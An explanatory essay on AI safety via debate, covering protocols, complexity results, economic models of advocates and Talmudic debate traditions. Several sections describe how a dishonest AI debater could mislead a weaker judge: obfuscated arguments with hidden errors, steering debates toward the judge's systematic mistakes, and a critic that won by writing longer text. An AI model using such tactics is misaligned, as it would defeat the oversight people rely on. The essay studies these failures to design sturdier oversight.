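# Does Debate Find the Truth When the Debaters Are Highly Skilled? Argument Traditions, Courts and AI Oversight

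## Debate between AI systems and the question of skilled debaters

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people responsible for them. Two systems argue for opposite answers to a question, or one answers and the other criticises the answer, and a weaker judge, either a person or a smaller AI model, decides who won. Developers then train the systems on the verdicts, so over many rounds they learn to argue in whatever way wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, set out the idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is part of scalable oversight, a field that looks for ways to supervise AI on tasks that the supervisors cannot check unaided.

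The main worry about debate is that the winning side may be wrong. Debate can find the truth only if the side with the true answer has some advantage, even when both debaters argue far better than the judge.

### Why a supervisor might learn from an argument

Companies train chatbots partly on human ratings, a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, and training makes the kind of answer they prefer more likely. This works when the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. When they cannot, the same procedure trains a model to sound truthful whether or not it is, as *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael gives the example of someone who asks an AI for a big report on public policy or scientific experiments but does not understand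 the science well enough to judge the report.

A supervisor can also fail because there is too much material to review. In 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated a hack involving a swarm of AI agents that left about 1,300 transcripts of their reasoning. Hall and Thompson (2026) write in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that the investigators had to use other AI systems to get through the material, at a cost of roughly $400,000, and still had doubts afterwards about whether those systems' reports were truthful.

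Supporters of debate hope that people can often follow a criticism they would never have found themselves. Irving and colleagues begin with tasks a person can demonstrate, then turn to tasks, such as a robot's backflip, that the person cannot demonstrate but can recognise when done well. In harder cases, an answer has flaws too subtle for the person to notice, and developers could train a second system to point them out. The second system's criticism might be wrong, so the first system needs a chance to reply, and the second a chance to answer the reply. Continuing this exchange produces a debate. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. A novice cannot assess a single move by AlphaZero, a program that plays Go better than any human. But if a second copy of the program plays the best countermove, and the two copies continue to the end of the game, the novice only has to count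 the score.

### One debate, from question to reward

The worked example in the 2018 paper is a choice of holiday. Two copies of the same system, Alice and Bob, answer the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the judge now leans towards Alaska. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater resigns, expecting that no further statement would change the judge's mind. The judge then names the winner.

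The judge would have been wrong to stop when Bali first looked obvious, or after hearing about the passport. The judge also never hears about Bali's beaches or the Alaskan summer, because a debate covers only one line through a very large tree of possible arguments. This keeps the debate short enough for a person to follow, but the line can represent the whole tree only if the debaters choose it well. If Alice is a strong debater and the passport was her best attack, its failure is a reason to think that her other attacks would have failed too. A weak debater may not have thought of the better attack, so the method needs skilled debaters to work.

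The verdict then becomes a reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) describe a version they ran at Google DeepMind, where Alice solves a mathematics problem and Bob argues that the solution is wrong. A weaker model judges the exchange eight times. If six of the eight votes go to Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25; the two rewards always add up to 1. Training then makes the arguments that earned more reward more likely. The researchers kept the answer key out of the reward, because the tasks for which they intend debate would have no answer key, and used it to measure how often the judge was right. After training, the system can answer questions without holding a debate each time.

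### Consultancy, the usual comparison

To test whether the second debater contributes anything, Michael and colleagues introduced a comparison they call consultancy. The judge faces the same question and the same two answers as in a debate, but talks to a single consultant, who argues for the right answer half of the time and for the wrong one the other half. The judge questions the consultant and decides when to stop. In their experiment, the questions were about short stories that the judge had not read. The consultant could write twice as much per turn as a debater, so that the judge saw equal amounts of text either way.

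Consultancy imitates the worst case of RLHF, in which the judge hears from a single expert it cannot trust and nobody objects. It may be too easy for debate to beat. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, note that a consultant who argues for the wrong answer half of the time is a weak baseline, and they also measure how well the judge does without any AI help. Debate is of little use if it beats consultancy but the judge does no better than it would alone.

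### The claim about lying, and Aristotle's version

Irving and colleagues' central claim is that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical question whose answer could differ between settings. If the claim holds, lying lets the opponent win, so training should eliminate it. They hope that both debaters would then tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium of the game (a state in which neither debater could do better by changing strategy alone).

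The claim compares the difficulty of lying with the difficulty of refuting a lie. It does not require the truth to be appealing at first. Bob may say something false and appealing, and the claim still holds if Alice can refute it to this particular judge in the space allowed. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research agenda also from 2018, restates the assumption slightly differently, supposing that an agent finds it easier to tell the truth than to lie. It also raises the question of whether people could judge debaters who are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

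*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) points out that a false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false. In the game Irving and colleagues designed, neither debater has to defend a falsehood, and both may give the same answer. Experimenters, however, usually assign one debater the wrong answer. They are then measuring how well a system can defend a falsehood on instruction, which is related to the original claim about lying but not quite the same.

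Aristotle held a similar belief in the fourth century BC. He writes in the *Rhetoric* (1355a) that what is true and better is, generally speaking, "naturally always easier to prove and more likely to persuade". He reasons that people have a sufficient natural capacity for the truth and reach it in most cases. He also holds that the true and the just are naturally superior to their opposites, so a wrong decision must be the fault of the advocates who spoke for the right side. This is one of his reasons for thinking rhetoric worth studying.

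Blaming every defeat of the truth on bad advocacy is perhaps too convenient, because no verdict could then count against the belief that the truth tends to win. A fair test would need cases in which both sides had equally good advocates. Aristotle also concedes that even a speaker with the most exact knowledge will find some audiences hard to persuade, and has to argue with them from what people already accept. This is hard to reconcile with his optimism. The judge in AI debate is by design the least informed party, so it could easily be that sort of audience.

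### Skill level and skill gap

Aristotle's bad advocates lose because the other side argues better. This explanation depends on a difference in skill, so it doesn't cover debates in which both speakers are excellent. Let *a* be the skill of the debater with the true answer and *b* the skill of the debater with the false one. The skill gap is *a* − *b*. The skill level is how high *a* and *b* both are. The truth advantage is the edge that the true side has when *a* = *b*.

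Suppose, to use invented figures, that the true side wins 70% of debates between equally matched beginners. If it wins 90% between equally matched champions, then skill helps the judge. If it wins only 55%, skill has removed most of the true side's advantage, and if it wins 40%, the judge would do better to believe the loser. Cases where a champion beats a beginner while defending the wrong answer don't show how often the true side wins between equally matched champions, although people often cite them as if they did.

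There are reasonable grounds to expect the 90% world. A better debater misses fewer flaws and picks the right one to press. Michael and colleagues examined judges' mistakes in debates between people and traced 46% of them to an honest debater missing an important argument or piece of evidence. Such mistakes should become rarer as debaters improve. In consultancy, the largest problem was the consultant obscuring relevant evidence, which should get worse with more skill.

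But a debater on the wrong side has as much reason to obscure the evidence as a dishonest consultant. Such a debater might learn to build an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument containing an error that neither the opponent nor the judge can find. The debater might also exploit the judge's biases and prior beliefs, which Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) call judge hacking in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Judge hacking can be as simple as writing more, and Kenton, Janzer and colleagues had to cap the length of critiques because their critic had begun to win almost every debate that way. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, warn that honesty might win in an experiment with randomly chosen debaters even though more practised debaters would learn to lie successfully. They guess, from intuition, that debate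 strengthens the judge's reasoning if the judge's ability is above some threshold, and strengthens the judge's biases if it is below.

Irving and colleagues' proposal does require the gap in skill between the debaters to be small. They write that if Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may be able to lie in ways that Bob cannot refute. Using two copies of one system mostly solves this problem, but answering and criticising are different tasks, and one may give its debater an advantage. Copying does not reduce the gap between the debaters and the judge, which grows whenever *a* and *b* rise together and the judge stays the same.

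Very skilled AI persuaders already exist. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, all at least semifinalists at a major international competition and four of them world champions. In written conversations about British policy, the AI systems moved people's agreement 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did. Much of the advantage seems to have come from providing more information. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and writing speed, debaters who had received extra coaching matched it. Nobody argued the other side in these conversations, and the policy questions had no agreed correct answers, so the result is evidence of how skilled AI persuaders are but not of whether the truthful side has an advantage in debate.

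### Three questions to ask of any evidence

Three questions from Irving and Askell's discussion of how to run debate experiments apply equally well to laboratories, courtrooms and seminaries.

Researchers can tell whether a debate's verdict was correct only if they know the right answer independently of the argument. But debate is meant for questions where no other source of truth exists. If there were one, developers would train on it directly. Experimenters therefore use questions whose answers they know and the judge does not, and hope that the results carry over to the questions debate is meant for. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute doubts that they will. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, she points out that the early tests had clearly right or wrong answers, as mathematics does, while many real questions are "very gray".

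If one debater is more skilled than the other, the result may reflect only that difference. Outside experiments, the two sides are rarely matched for skill on purpose, and a rich litigant can usually hire the better lawyer.

Debate depends on what the judge can check. Irving and Askell give the example of a coin that both debaters have seen and the judge has not. No amount of argument will help, because the judge has nothing to check either debater's claim against. But even a small check can help a lot. In one informal game, the debaters argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and the judge can verify a single pixel. The honest player usually wins by forcing the liar to make claims about smaller and smaller patches of the picture. The judge also has to use the check. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that criticism helps only judges who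 treat it as a set of claims to verify, rather than merely summarising it as testimony.

### Why human traditions of argument are relevant

In the original proposal, Irving and colleagues call adversarial debates between people a useful analogy and single out legal argument, in which experts explain technical matters to juries that know nothing about them. They thought that understanding better when legal arguments reach the truth would help in designing debates for machines. Researchers have been training AI debaters for only a few years, while courts and religious schools have trained people to argue for centuries and rewarded the best with careers and reputations. Some of those people wrote about how they thought the training had affected them.

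The analogy is loose in places. A lawyer who finds that the other side is right cannot switch sides, whereas an AI debater in the 2018 design may give any answer. Competitive debaters lose marks for leaving any of their opponents' arguments unanswered, but an AI debater only needs to show that one of its opponent's arguments is false.

A more serious difficulty is that courts and religious schools often lack ground truth. A trial verdict is frequently the best available account of what happened, so there is nothing to check it against. When scholars dispute what a sacred text requires, there may be no answer outside the tradition. These institutions can therefore rarely provide accuracy rates for debaters at different levels of skill. They can still offer the judgement of experienced people about whether their most brilliant colleagues were also the most reliable, and a record of the rules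 they made when they concluded that those colleagues were not.

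## What theory predicts when both sides are highly skilled

Theorists can assume two perfect advocates, which courts and religious schools never see, and work out who would win. The main results come from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them, and from economics, where several models describe rival parties showing evidence to a decision-maker. In most of these results debate favours the truth, and in a few it does so overwhelmingly, but the results depend on assumptions that a very good liar would have reason to undermine.

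### A judge who checks one step

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a simple computer program, give the debaters unlimited computing power, and ask which questions this judge can settle. The program has to run in polynomial time, which means the number of steps it takes may grow like a fixed power of the question's length *n*, such as *n*², but not exponentially, like 2ⁿ.

Working alone, the judge can settle problems in the class P, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. With one adviser who offers solutions, the judge can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check, as with a completed sudoku. Adding an opponent lets the judge settle harder problems. Suppose Alice makes one statement *x* and Bob makes one reply *y*. Alice should win if she has a statement that survives every possible reply, which is written ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1.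 This means that there is an *x* such that, for all *y*, the judge *H* decides question *q* in Alice's favour. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for all" and lets the judge settle harder problems still. If the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question, a debate between perfect players settles every problem in PSPACE.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on running time. It includes playing Go perfectly when the number of turns is limited, and simulating a deterministic physical system for an exponential number of steps.

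Irving and colleagues illustrate the method by counting prime numbers. In a small version of their example, Alice says there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are actually 172. She has to split her count into the primes below 512 and the primes from 512 upwards, where the true figures are 97 and 75. If her two figures don't add up to 173, the judge sees the error at once. If they do, at least one of them is false, so Bob points to a false one and Alice has to split that range in half again. After ten splits she is making a claim about a single number, perhaps that 1,001 is prime. The judge divides it by 7 and gets 143, so Alice loses.

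The judge did only a few additions and one check, without having to search for the lie. Alice committed to figures and Bob chose which one she defended next, so the dispute shrank until the judge could handle it. Doubling the original range adds only one round. An honest Alice is safe because her count is correct for every range Bob could pick.

Later work extended this result by adding cross-examination, in which a debater can question an earlier copy of the opponent. The copy hasn't seen the later argument, so it can't adjust its definitions to fit. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), this expands the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to the larger class NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long.

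The judge doesn't need to read much either. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (zeros and ones) that a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. For example, a computation might be a circuit with a million gates, each of which turns two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names a gate that he says she got wrong. The judge reads the gate's number, which takes about 20 bits because 2²⁰ is roughly a million, and then three more bits for the gate's claimed output and its two inputs, or about 23 in total. The paper proves that log₂ *s* + 3 bits are enough for a circuit of any size *s*. It also proves that a judge who reads only on the order of log *n* bits can decide everything in PSPACE/poly, a close relative of PSPACE, and nothing outside it.

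Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume all-powerful debaters and count only what the judge reads. Their measure leaves out the length of Alice's text and the work of finding the faulty gate. Debate would look very efficient if the judge's time were the only scarce resource.

### What the proofs take for granted

Irving and colleagues present their PSPACE result as an analogy and acknowledge what it leaves out. Their judge has limited powers but never makes a mistake. The debaters can compute anything and are equally strong. Both play perfectly, so training must be able to produce perfect or nearly perfect play. The question must also break down into pieces that the judge can check.

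Training might not reach optimal play. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose for a while to a debater that has gone back to lying. An imperfect debater who is losing also has little reason to keep the argument clear if the judge only names a winner. The margin of defeat then doesn't matter, and confusion offers some chance of winning. A Go player who is behind may start a large fight for the same reason.

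Some questions don't divide neatly into parts. Counting works because the judge can add up the parts, but it is less clear how a debate should handle evidence that people combine in subtler ways. Simulations that involve chance cause a different problem, because a dishonest Alice can choose the random events so that each step looks plausible while the final outcome is extremely improbable, leaving Bob no single false step to point to.

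The judge may also struggle with the last step, even when it is small. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in which Alice says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. The debaters narrow their dispute to one inference, but it uses terms that the judge has never seen. A person can sometimes check the logic of a sentence without understanding all its words. It is an empirical question whether people can do this reliably when an opponent is trying to mislead them.

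The assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power is probably the most damaging. If Alice is lying, she can make up her figures instantly, but Bob has to know how many primes each half of her count contains to point to the false one. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(*n*/2) steps for numbers up to *n* binary digits long. When *n* is 200, that is about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, more than any real debater could carry out.

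### Obfuscated arguments

In 2020 Beth Barnes, working with Paul Christiano, described how a liar could use this imbalance. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) credits Barnes with showing that the debate protocols of the time would fail if the debaters were equally powerful but had limited computing power.

Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with an argument of 1,000 steps. All of them have to hold, but exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can be certain that the conclusion is wrong, perhaps because he has a good argument for the opposite, but he can't tell the judge which step is false. A judge who checks 10 steps at random finds the false one 1% of the time. To have a 90% chance of finding it, the judge would have to check 900.

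The judge therefore learns almost nothing from ten clean checks. If the judge began with even odds between a sound argument and one with a single hidden error, they raise the probability that the argument is sound from 50% to 50.3%. Bob can insist that there must be an error somewhere, but a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument of 1,000 steps, and the judge would have no good way to tell the two situations apart.

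Cryptography provides an example. Some very large numbers are known to be composite (the product of smaller numbers), although nobody has found their factors. Alice claims that such a number is prime. She picks a value *X* and offers two steps: the number has no prime factor below *X*, and it has none from *X* upwards. Bob can prove by a standard test that the number is composite, so at least one of her steps is false. To say which, he would need to know something about the factors, and these numbers are useful for keeping secrets because their factors are hard to find. Barnes and Christiano used this example because it shows the structure plainly. They did not think this trick would defeat a real debate, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments of this form.

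They worried more about physics. Their team had been running debates between people on physics problems, changing the rules whenever a dishonest debater found a way to exploit them. Eventually they met a tactic they couldn't prevent. The dishonest debater would build a long argument from plausible steps, and the honest one, who knew as much physics, could not find the mistake. As far as the team could tell, a dishonest debater could do this for every question they were studying. An experienced physicist might find such an argument suspiciously messy, but that feeling comes from having solved many problems and is hard to justify to a judge step by step.

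These debates involved a small group of people and a narrow range of problems, so they don't show how often the tactic would win in general, but they do show that the problem can arise in practice. Its absence from later experiments isn't reassuring. In an online discussion, Irving judges that the later experiments on scalable oversight have been too underpowered to detect it.

More skill on both sides doesn't obviously help, because the honest debater can search longer arguments for errors but the liar can also write longer ones. Li and colleagues note that finding the flawed sub-problem in an argument may take far more computation than creating the sub-problems did. Where it does, the liar will pull ahead if both debaters improve at the same rate. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debaters with limited computing power can establish only what they could have written out in full for a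 judge to check, which is much less than PSPACE.

### Protocols in which Bob need not find the error

Theorists have responded by changing the rules to reduce the honest debater's work. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras introduced doubly-efficient debate in 2023. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the honest side in this protocol needs only a polynomial amount of computation, and a dishonest side gains nothing from having exponentially more. This guarantee is unusually strong, but it covers a limited set of problems, because the honest debater must be able to carry out the whole argument with the computation it has. Li and colleagues point out that if each claim rests on *q* sub-claims, through *d* levels, the work grows like *q*ᵈ. With 99 sub-claims per claim and ten levels, that is about 10²⁰ pieces of work.

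The same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice then picks a sub-claim and argues that his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. Bob doesn't have to know which sub-claim is false. If one in 1,000 is false and neither debater can tell which, he can give each a probability of 99.9%, and Alice can't gain by challenging any of his estimates.

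The judge can't yet reach a verdict from those estimates. If the conclusion needs all 1,000 steps, each 99.9% likely and treated as independent, its probability is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If every step were certain, the conclusion would be too, so a difference of a tenth of a percentage point per step separates a true conclusion from a doubtful one. Prover-estimator debate therefore requires *stability*, meaning that small changes in the estimates must not change the conclusion much. Irving also lists the requirement that Alice know how to answer the sub-claims correctly. Otherwise, a mathematical trick could satisfy the stability requirement by rewriting a question so that it appears to have a lot of independent evidence.

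Li and colleagues have since found a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. In their example, Alice has written a social-science paper and must defend one of its statistical assumptions. The parties agree to accept the assumption if a majority of the published papers in the field are correct and support it. Alice lists two thirds of the papers as meeting this test. If no more than half do, she has wrongly listed at least a sixth of all the papers (2/3 − 1/2), which is at least a quarter of her list. Bob picks a paper from the list at random and has at least a one in four chance of catching her. If she instead lists 50 papers out of 99, a single false entry could change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. The rules let him object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and if he can demonstrate this, she loses immediately.

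Li and colleagues measure this with a quantity called fractional block sensitivity, ρ. Each sub-claim gets a weight of zero or more, chosen so that any set of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. ρ is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. If Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probability proportional to its weight, he hits an error with probability at least 1/ρ. For the two-thirds majority, ρ is 4. For a chain of 1,000 steps that must all hold, ρ is 1,000. If the sub-claims have their own sub-claims, through *d* levels, one run of the debate catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this is 1 in 64, and 200 runs catch the lie about 96% of the time. If each claim rested on 99 sub-claims, checking everything would mean looking at 970,299 items.

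This is a real improvement when the debaters are skilled. Alice gains nothing by hiding an error cleverly, because Bob isn't looking for it. He only needs to understand how her argument fits together. Honesty is also each side's best strategy on every individual question, whatever the other side does. Prover-estimator debate has a weaker guarantee, which holds on average over many questions, and Bob may need a different and complicated response to each dishonest strategy Alice might adopt.

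But the rule against sensitive arguments also applies to honest debaters. If Alice is honest but her only argument is a chain of 1,000 steps, she will lose unless she can find a sturdier one. Li and colleagues prove that cleverer rules can't remove this limit when the judge is a black box, which debaters can question but can't see inside. Any protocol then needs on the order of ρᵈ questions to find a flaw reliably. We don't yet know how many of the questions people want to ask AI systems have sturdy arguments. Barnes and Christiano thought that many important decisions did not have them.

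### Judges who make predictable mistakes

Every protocol described so far ends with a small question that the judge answers correctly. If a judge sometimes makes random errors, asking again or asking several people will usually correct them. Systematic errors, which the judge makes every time, are more dangerous because a debater can learn what they are.

Suppose a judge is wrong about 2% of small questions, and always the same ones. If debates ended on questions drawn at random, 2% of the verdicts would be wrong. But Alice decides how to break up her claim, so she has some influence over where a debate ends. If she could always steer it to one of the questions the judge gets wrong, she could win every time with a false answer. The judge's average accuracy on small questions would still be 98%, but that average would not predict how well the judge performs against her.

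Skilled debaters may correct a judge's errors instead of exploiting them. Irving and colleagues expected perfect players to try to influence the judge's *belief bias*, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. They thought this would help if the bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and do harm otherwise. But even a correct objection may fail. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it as a flaw.

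According to Carro and colleagues, theoretical work from 2026 by Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues showed that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argued that diverse juries might reduce the risk. If three judges are each wrong 20% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority of them is wrong only 10.4% of the time. If all three make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, as often as a single judge. A jury therefore helps to the extent that its members make different mistakes, and a dishonest debater would look for the ones they share.

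Irving proposed another remedy in 2025, while working at the UK AI Security Institute. He assumed that the judge is wrong about at most a small share ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Bob may then mark up to that share of the questions as unreliable and replace the judge's answers to them with whatever he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins exactly when there is an argument for her side that doesn't depend on any small group of the judge's answers.

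It is hard to decide what ε is a share of. If ε is 1% of all the questions people ordinarily ask, Bob can probably fit every question relevant to this debate into his allowance, and then Alice can never win. If ε is 1% of the questions that trained debaters put to the judge, the allowance is more sensible, but those questions may be so odd that a judge who is right about 99% of ordinary questions would be wrong about most of them.

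Theorists who know this work well still disagree about the wider prospects for AI alignment. *Transcript*, published by the LessWrong contributor gustaf (2026), gives the text of a 90-minute debate between Irving and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. They began by taking turns naming beliefs they suspected the other would reject. Yudkowsky expected that current human institutions, or anything close to them, could not achieve "superalignment", the alignment of AI systems far more capable than people. Irving signalled strong disagreement. They went on to discuss scalable oversight in depth. Yudkowsky's claim is partly about whether people would choose good protocols and apply them carefully, so no theorem about perfect debaters could settle it.

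### Economists' models of advocates

Economists studied a similar problem decades earlier, with lawyers, lobbyists and salesmen in mind. In their models, the parties usually know more than the judge. The parties can hide evidence but cannot forge it.

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts set out the most favourable case for debate in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). A single seller who knows a car's faults will keep quiet about them. Sceptical buyers can protect themselves by assuming the worst about anything the seller leaves out, but naive buyers, who believe whatever the disclosed evidence suggests, will pay too much. If a rival knows the same facts and wants the opposite decision, even a naive judge decides as well as a fully informed one. Whenever hidden evidence would lead the judge to the wrong decision, one of the two parties prefers the right one and can secure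 it by revealing everything, so neither can gain from hiding evidence.

Eloquence makes no difference in this model. A party with the decisive document only has to produce it, so the side with the truth always wins, however skilled the debaters are. This result requires that both sides have access to all the relevant facts and that the judge understands what a fact means once it is presented. The first condition fails with an obfuscated argument, because the decisive fact is the location of an error that neither side can find. The second fails when an advocate can explain away a damning document.

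*Advocates* (1999), by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole, concerns effort more than honesty. An organisation has to choose between policy A, policy B and leaving things as they are. Evidence for only one policy justifies adopting it, but evidence for both cancels out and leaves things as they are. Suppose the organisation can base rewards only on its decision, and a single investigator is rewarded if it adopts either policy. An investigator who has found evidence for A doesn't want to find evidence for B, because that would forfeit the reward. The organisation does better to pay one advocate to look for evidence for A and another to look for evidence for B. This is a good argument for having two debaters instead of a single consultant, but it doesn't show that the better case will win if the advocates have skills other than finding evidence.

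*Naive, Biased, yet Bayesian* (1996), by Luke Froeb and Bruce Kobayashi, shows that a jury can reach the right answer even when both sides show only the evidence that suits them and the jury doesn't allow for this. In a simplified version, a coin lands heads two thirds of the time and the jury has to estimate that share. The plaintiff wants a high estimate and the defendant a low one. Each pays for coin flips in private and shows the jury only the helpful results. The plaintiff needs 1.5 flips on average to get a head, and the defendant needs 3 to get a tail. If the jury's estimate is just the share of heads among the results it sees, the two sides spend the same amount, and the plaintiff shows two heads for every tail the defendant shows. The jury therefore correctly estimates that the coin lands heads two thirds of the time.

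This version also implies that a gap in skill distorts the verdict, while an equal rise in both sides' skill does not. Suppose that skill reduces the number of flips needed to find evidence. If both sides need half as many flips as before, they show more evidence in the same proportion, and the jury still concludes two thirds. If only the defendant improves, a tail takes 1.5 flips to find, the same as a head, and the jury concludes one half. But the model assumes that skill consists entirely of finding evidence, so it leaves out a party's ability to make a head look like a tail.

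Hyun Song Shin, in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1998), compares a judge who hears two opposed parties with one who investigates alone. Hearing the parties is better, even if the judge could find out as much on average as either of them, because the judge can count it against the party more likely to hold evidence if that party produces none. This requires the judge to know which party is better informed, which might be hard to tell with AI debaters. A capable debater would also have an incentive to seem ignorant.

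### Skill level in a toy model

Using two copies of one system closes most of the skill gap between debaters, but the problems that arise as both sides become more skilled are harder to prevent. Arguments become too long for either debater to search, and the debaters come to understand the judge's mistakes better than the judge does.

A simple formula keeps gap and level apart. It is an illustration and not a finding. Let *h* be the skill of the honest debater and *d* the skill of the dishonest one, and let *a* now stand for the truth advantage. The probability that the judge picks the correct answer is

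P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* + *h* − *d*)))

Chess ratings use a formula of the same shape to turn a difference in strength into a chance of winning. With *a* = 1 and equal skill, the judge is right 73% of the time, which matches the chance of winning for a chess player with a lead of about 174 rating points. If the dishonest debater is ahead by one unit of skill, that lead cancels the truth advantage and the judge is right 50% of the time. A lead of two units lowers this to 27%.

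When the debaters are equally skilled, *h* and *d* cancel, so accuracy depends only on *a*. Two champions produce the same accuracy as two beginners unless *a* changes as they improve. The 90%, 55% and 40% imagined earlier for evenly matched champions correspond to *a* = 2.2, 0.2 and −0.4. The theorems give different results on whether *a* grows or shrinks as both sides get better, because they describe different situations. With perfect debaters and an error-free judge, *a* is in effect infinite. On a question where the liar can always hide the error, it may be close to zero.

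An average can conceal this difference. Suppose that on half of all questions errors are easy to expose, so *a* = 3 and the judge is right 95% of the time. On the other half errors are impossible to expose, so *a* = 0 and the judge is right 50% of the time. Overall accuracy is 73%, the same as if *a* were 1 on every question. An experimenter who saw only the average might think that debate worked moderately well everywhere. A skilled liar would do best to argue in ways that turn questions of the first kind into questions of the second.

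For training, the sign of *a* matters more than its size. Suppose two equally skilled debaters can choose their answers and both tell the truth, so each wins half the time. If *a* = 0.2, a debater that switches to a lie wins only 45% of the time, and training will discourage the switch even though individual verdicts are barely better than chance. If *a* = −0.4, the same switch raises its win rate to 60%, and training will teach it to lie.

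## Talmudic pilpul and its critics from within

Rabbi Meir, who taught in the second century, could argue for a wrong ruling as convincingly as for a right one. In the Babylonian Talmud, a collection of rabbinic law and debate, a later rabbi named Aha bar Hanina says that nobody in Meir's generation was his equal, and asks why the sages did not settle the law according to Meir's opinion (Eruvin 13b). He answers that Meir's colleagues "were unable to ascertain the profundity of his opinion" (translation from Posen Library's *Conflicting Interpretations of the Law*). Meir would declare a ritually impure thing pure and justify the ruling, and he would also justify declaring a pure thing impure.

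Rashi, the eleventh-century French commentator, explained that Meir's colleagues could not tell which of his rulings were right, because he argued persuasively for the wrong ones too. On this reading, Meir's skill made his arguments of little use as evidence. A convincing argument is evidence for its conclusion only if such arguments are easier to find for true conclusions than for false ones. Suppose, to use invented figures, that Meir could argue convincingly for every correct ruling and for 95% of incorrect ones. A colleague who started at even odds would be only 51% sure that a ruling was correct after hearing Meir argue convincingly for it. A scholar who knew less law, and could argue convincingly for every correct ruling but only 20% of incorrect ones, would leave the colleague 83% sure.

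Meir had no equal, so the story is about one brilliant advocate before weaker judges, which is closer to consultancy than to debate. An opponent as skilled as Meir might have exposed his bad arguments, or might have made equally persuasive ones for the other side.

Rabbi Michael Abraham disputes Rashi's explanation in *I Did Not Fully Understand the Rabbi’s View*, an online exchange from 2020, objecting that the colleagues could have asked Meir what he thought the law was. One participant replies that Meir was giving analytical lectures, not practical rulings. Another points out that we know Meir's settled opinions, and the law still does not always follow them. This participant concludes that a sage may trust his own sense that a ruling is wrong, even when he can't find the flaw in a greater scholar's reasoning. Trusting that sense would be a sensible defence against an obfuscated argument,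 but a judge who relied on it would also reject some brilliant arguments that were correct.

Meir's contemporaries still valued him as a teacher. One was Judah ha-Nasi, who later compiled the Mishnah, the oldest layer of the Talmud. Judah said he was sharper than his colleagues because he had once sat behind Meir, and that he would have been sharper still if he had seen Meir's face, according to Sefaria's *The Oral Talmud with Benay Lappe and Dan Libenson Episode 13*.

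The same page of the Talmud describes two gifted students. Meir's disciple Symmachus could give 48 reasons why each impure thing was impure and 48 why each pure thing was pure. As worded, the passage describes only reasons for the right answer, though readers sometimes take it to mean that he argued both sides of every case. The other student, at the academy of Yavneh, had 150 reasons why a "creeping animal" was pure. This was bolder, because the Torah explicitly declares the carcasses of certain small creatures, such as mice and lizards, impure.

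Ravina, a later rabbi, also argues that the creeping animal is pure. A snake adds to the impurity in the world by killing and so creating corpses, yet it is pure. A creeping animal does not kill, so it should certainly be pure. The reply is that a thorn can kill too, and nobody thinks this affects whether a thorn is pure. One good counterexample defeats Ravina's argument, but answering the student at Yavneh would have taken 150 replies. The Jerusalem Talmud tells of a similar student, who could argue for either answer in a hundred ways. People said that he "did not know how to issue rulings", as Posen Library's *Yerushalmi Sanhedrin* translates it.

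### A skill the court required

The rabbis nevertheless wanted judges with this talent. In Sanhedrin 17a, Rav Judah cites his teacher Rav's rule that nobody may sit on the Sanhedrin, the ancient high court, unless he can show from the Torah that a creeping animal is pure. In the text on Sefaria, an online library, Rav then gives the snake argument himself and meets the same objection about the thorn.

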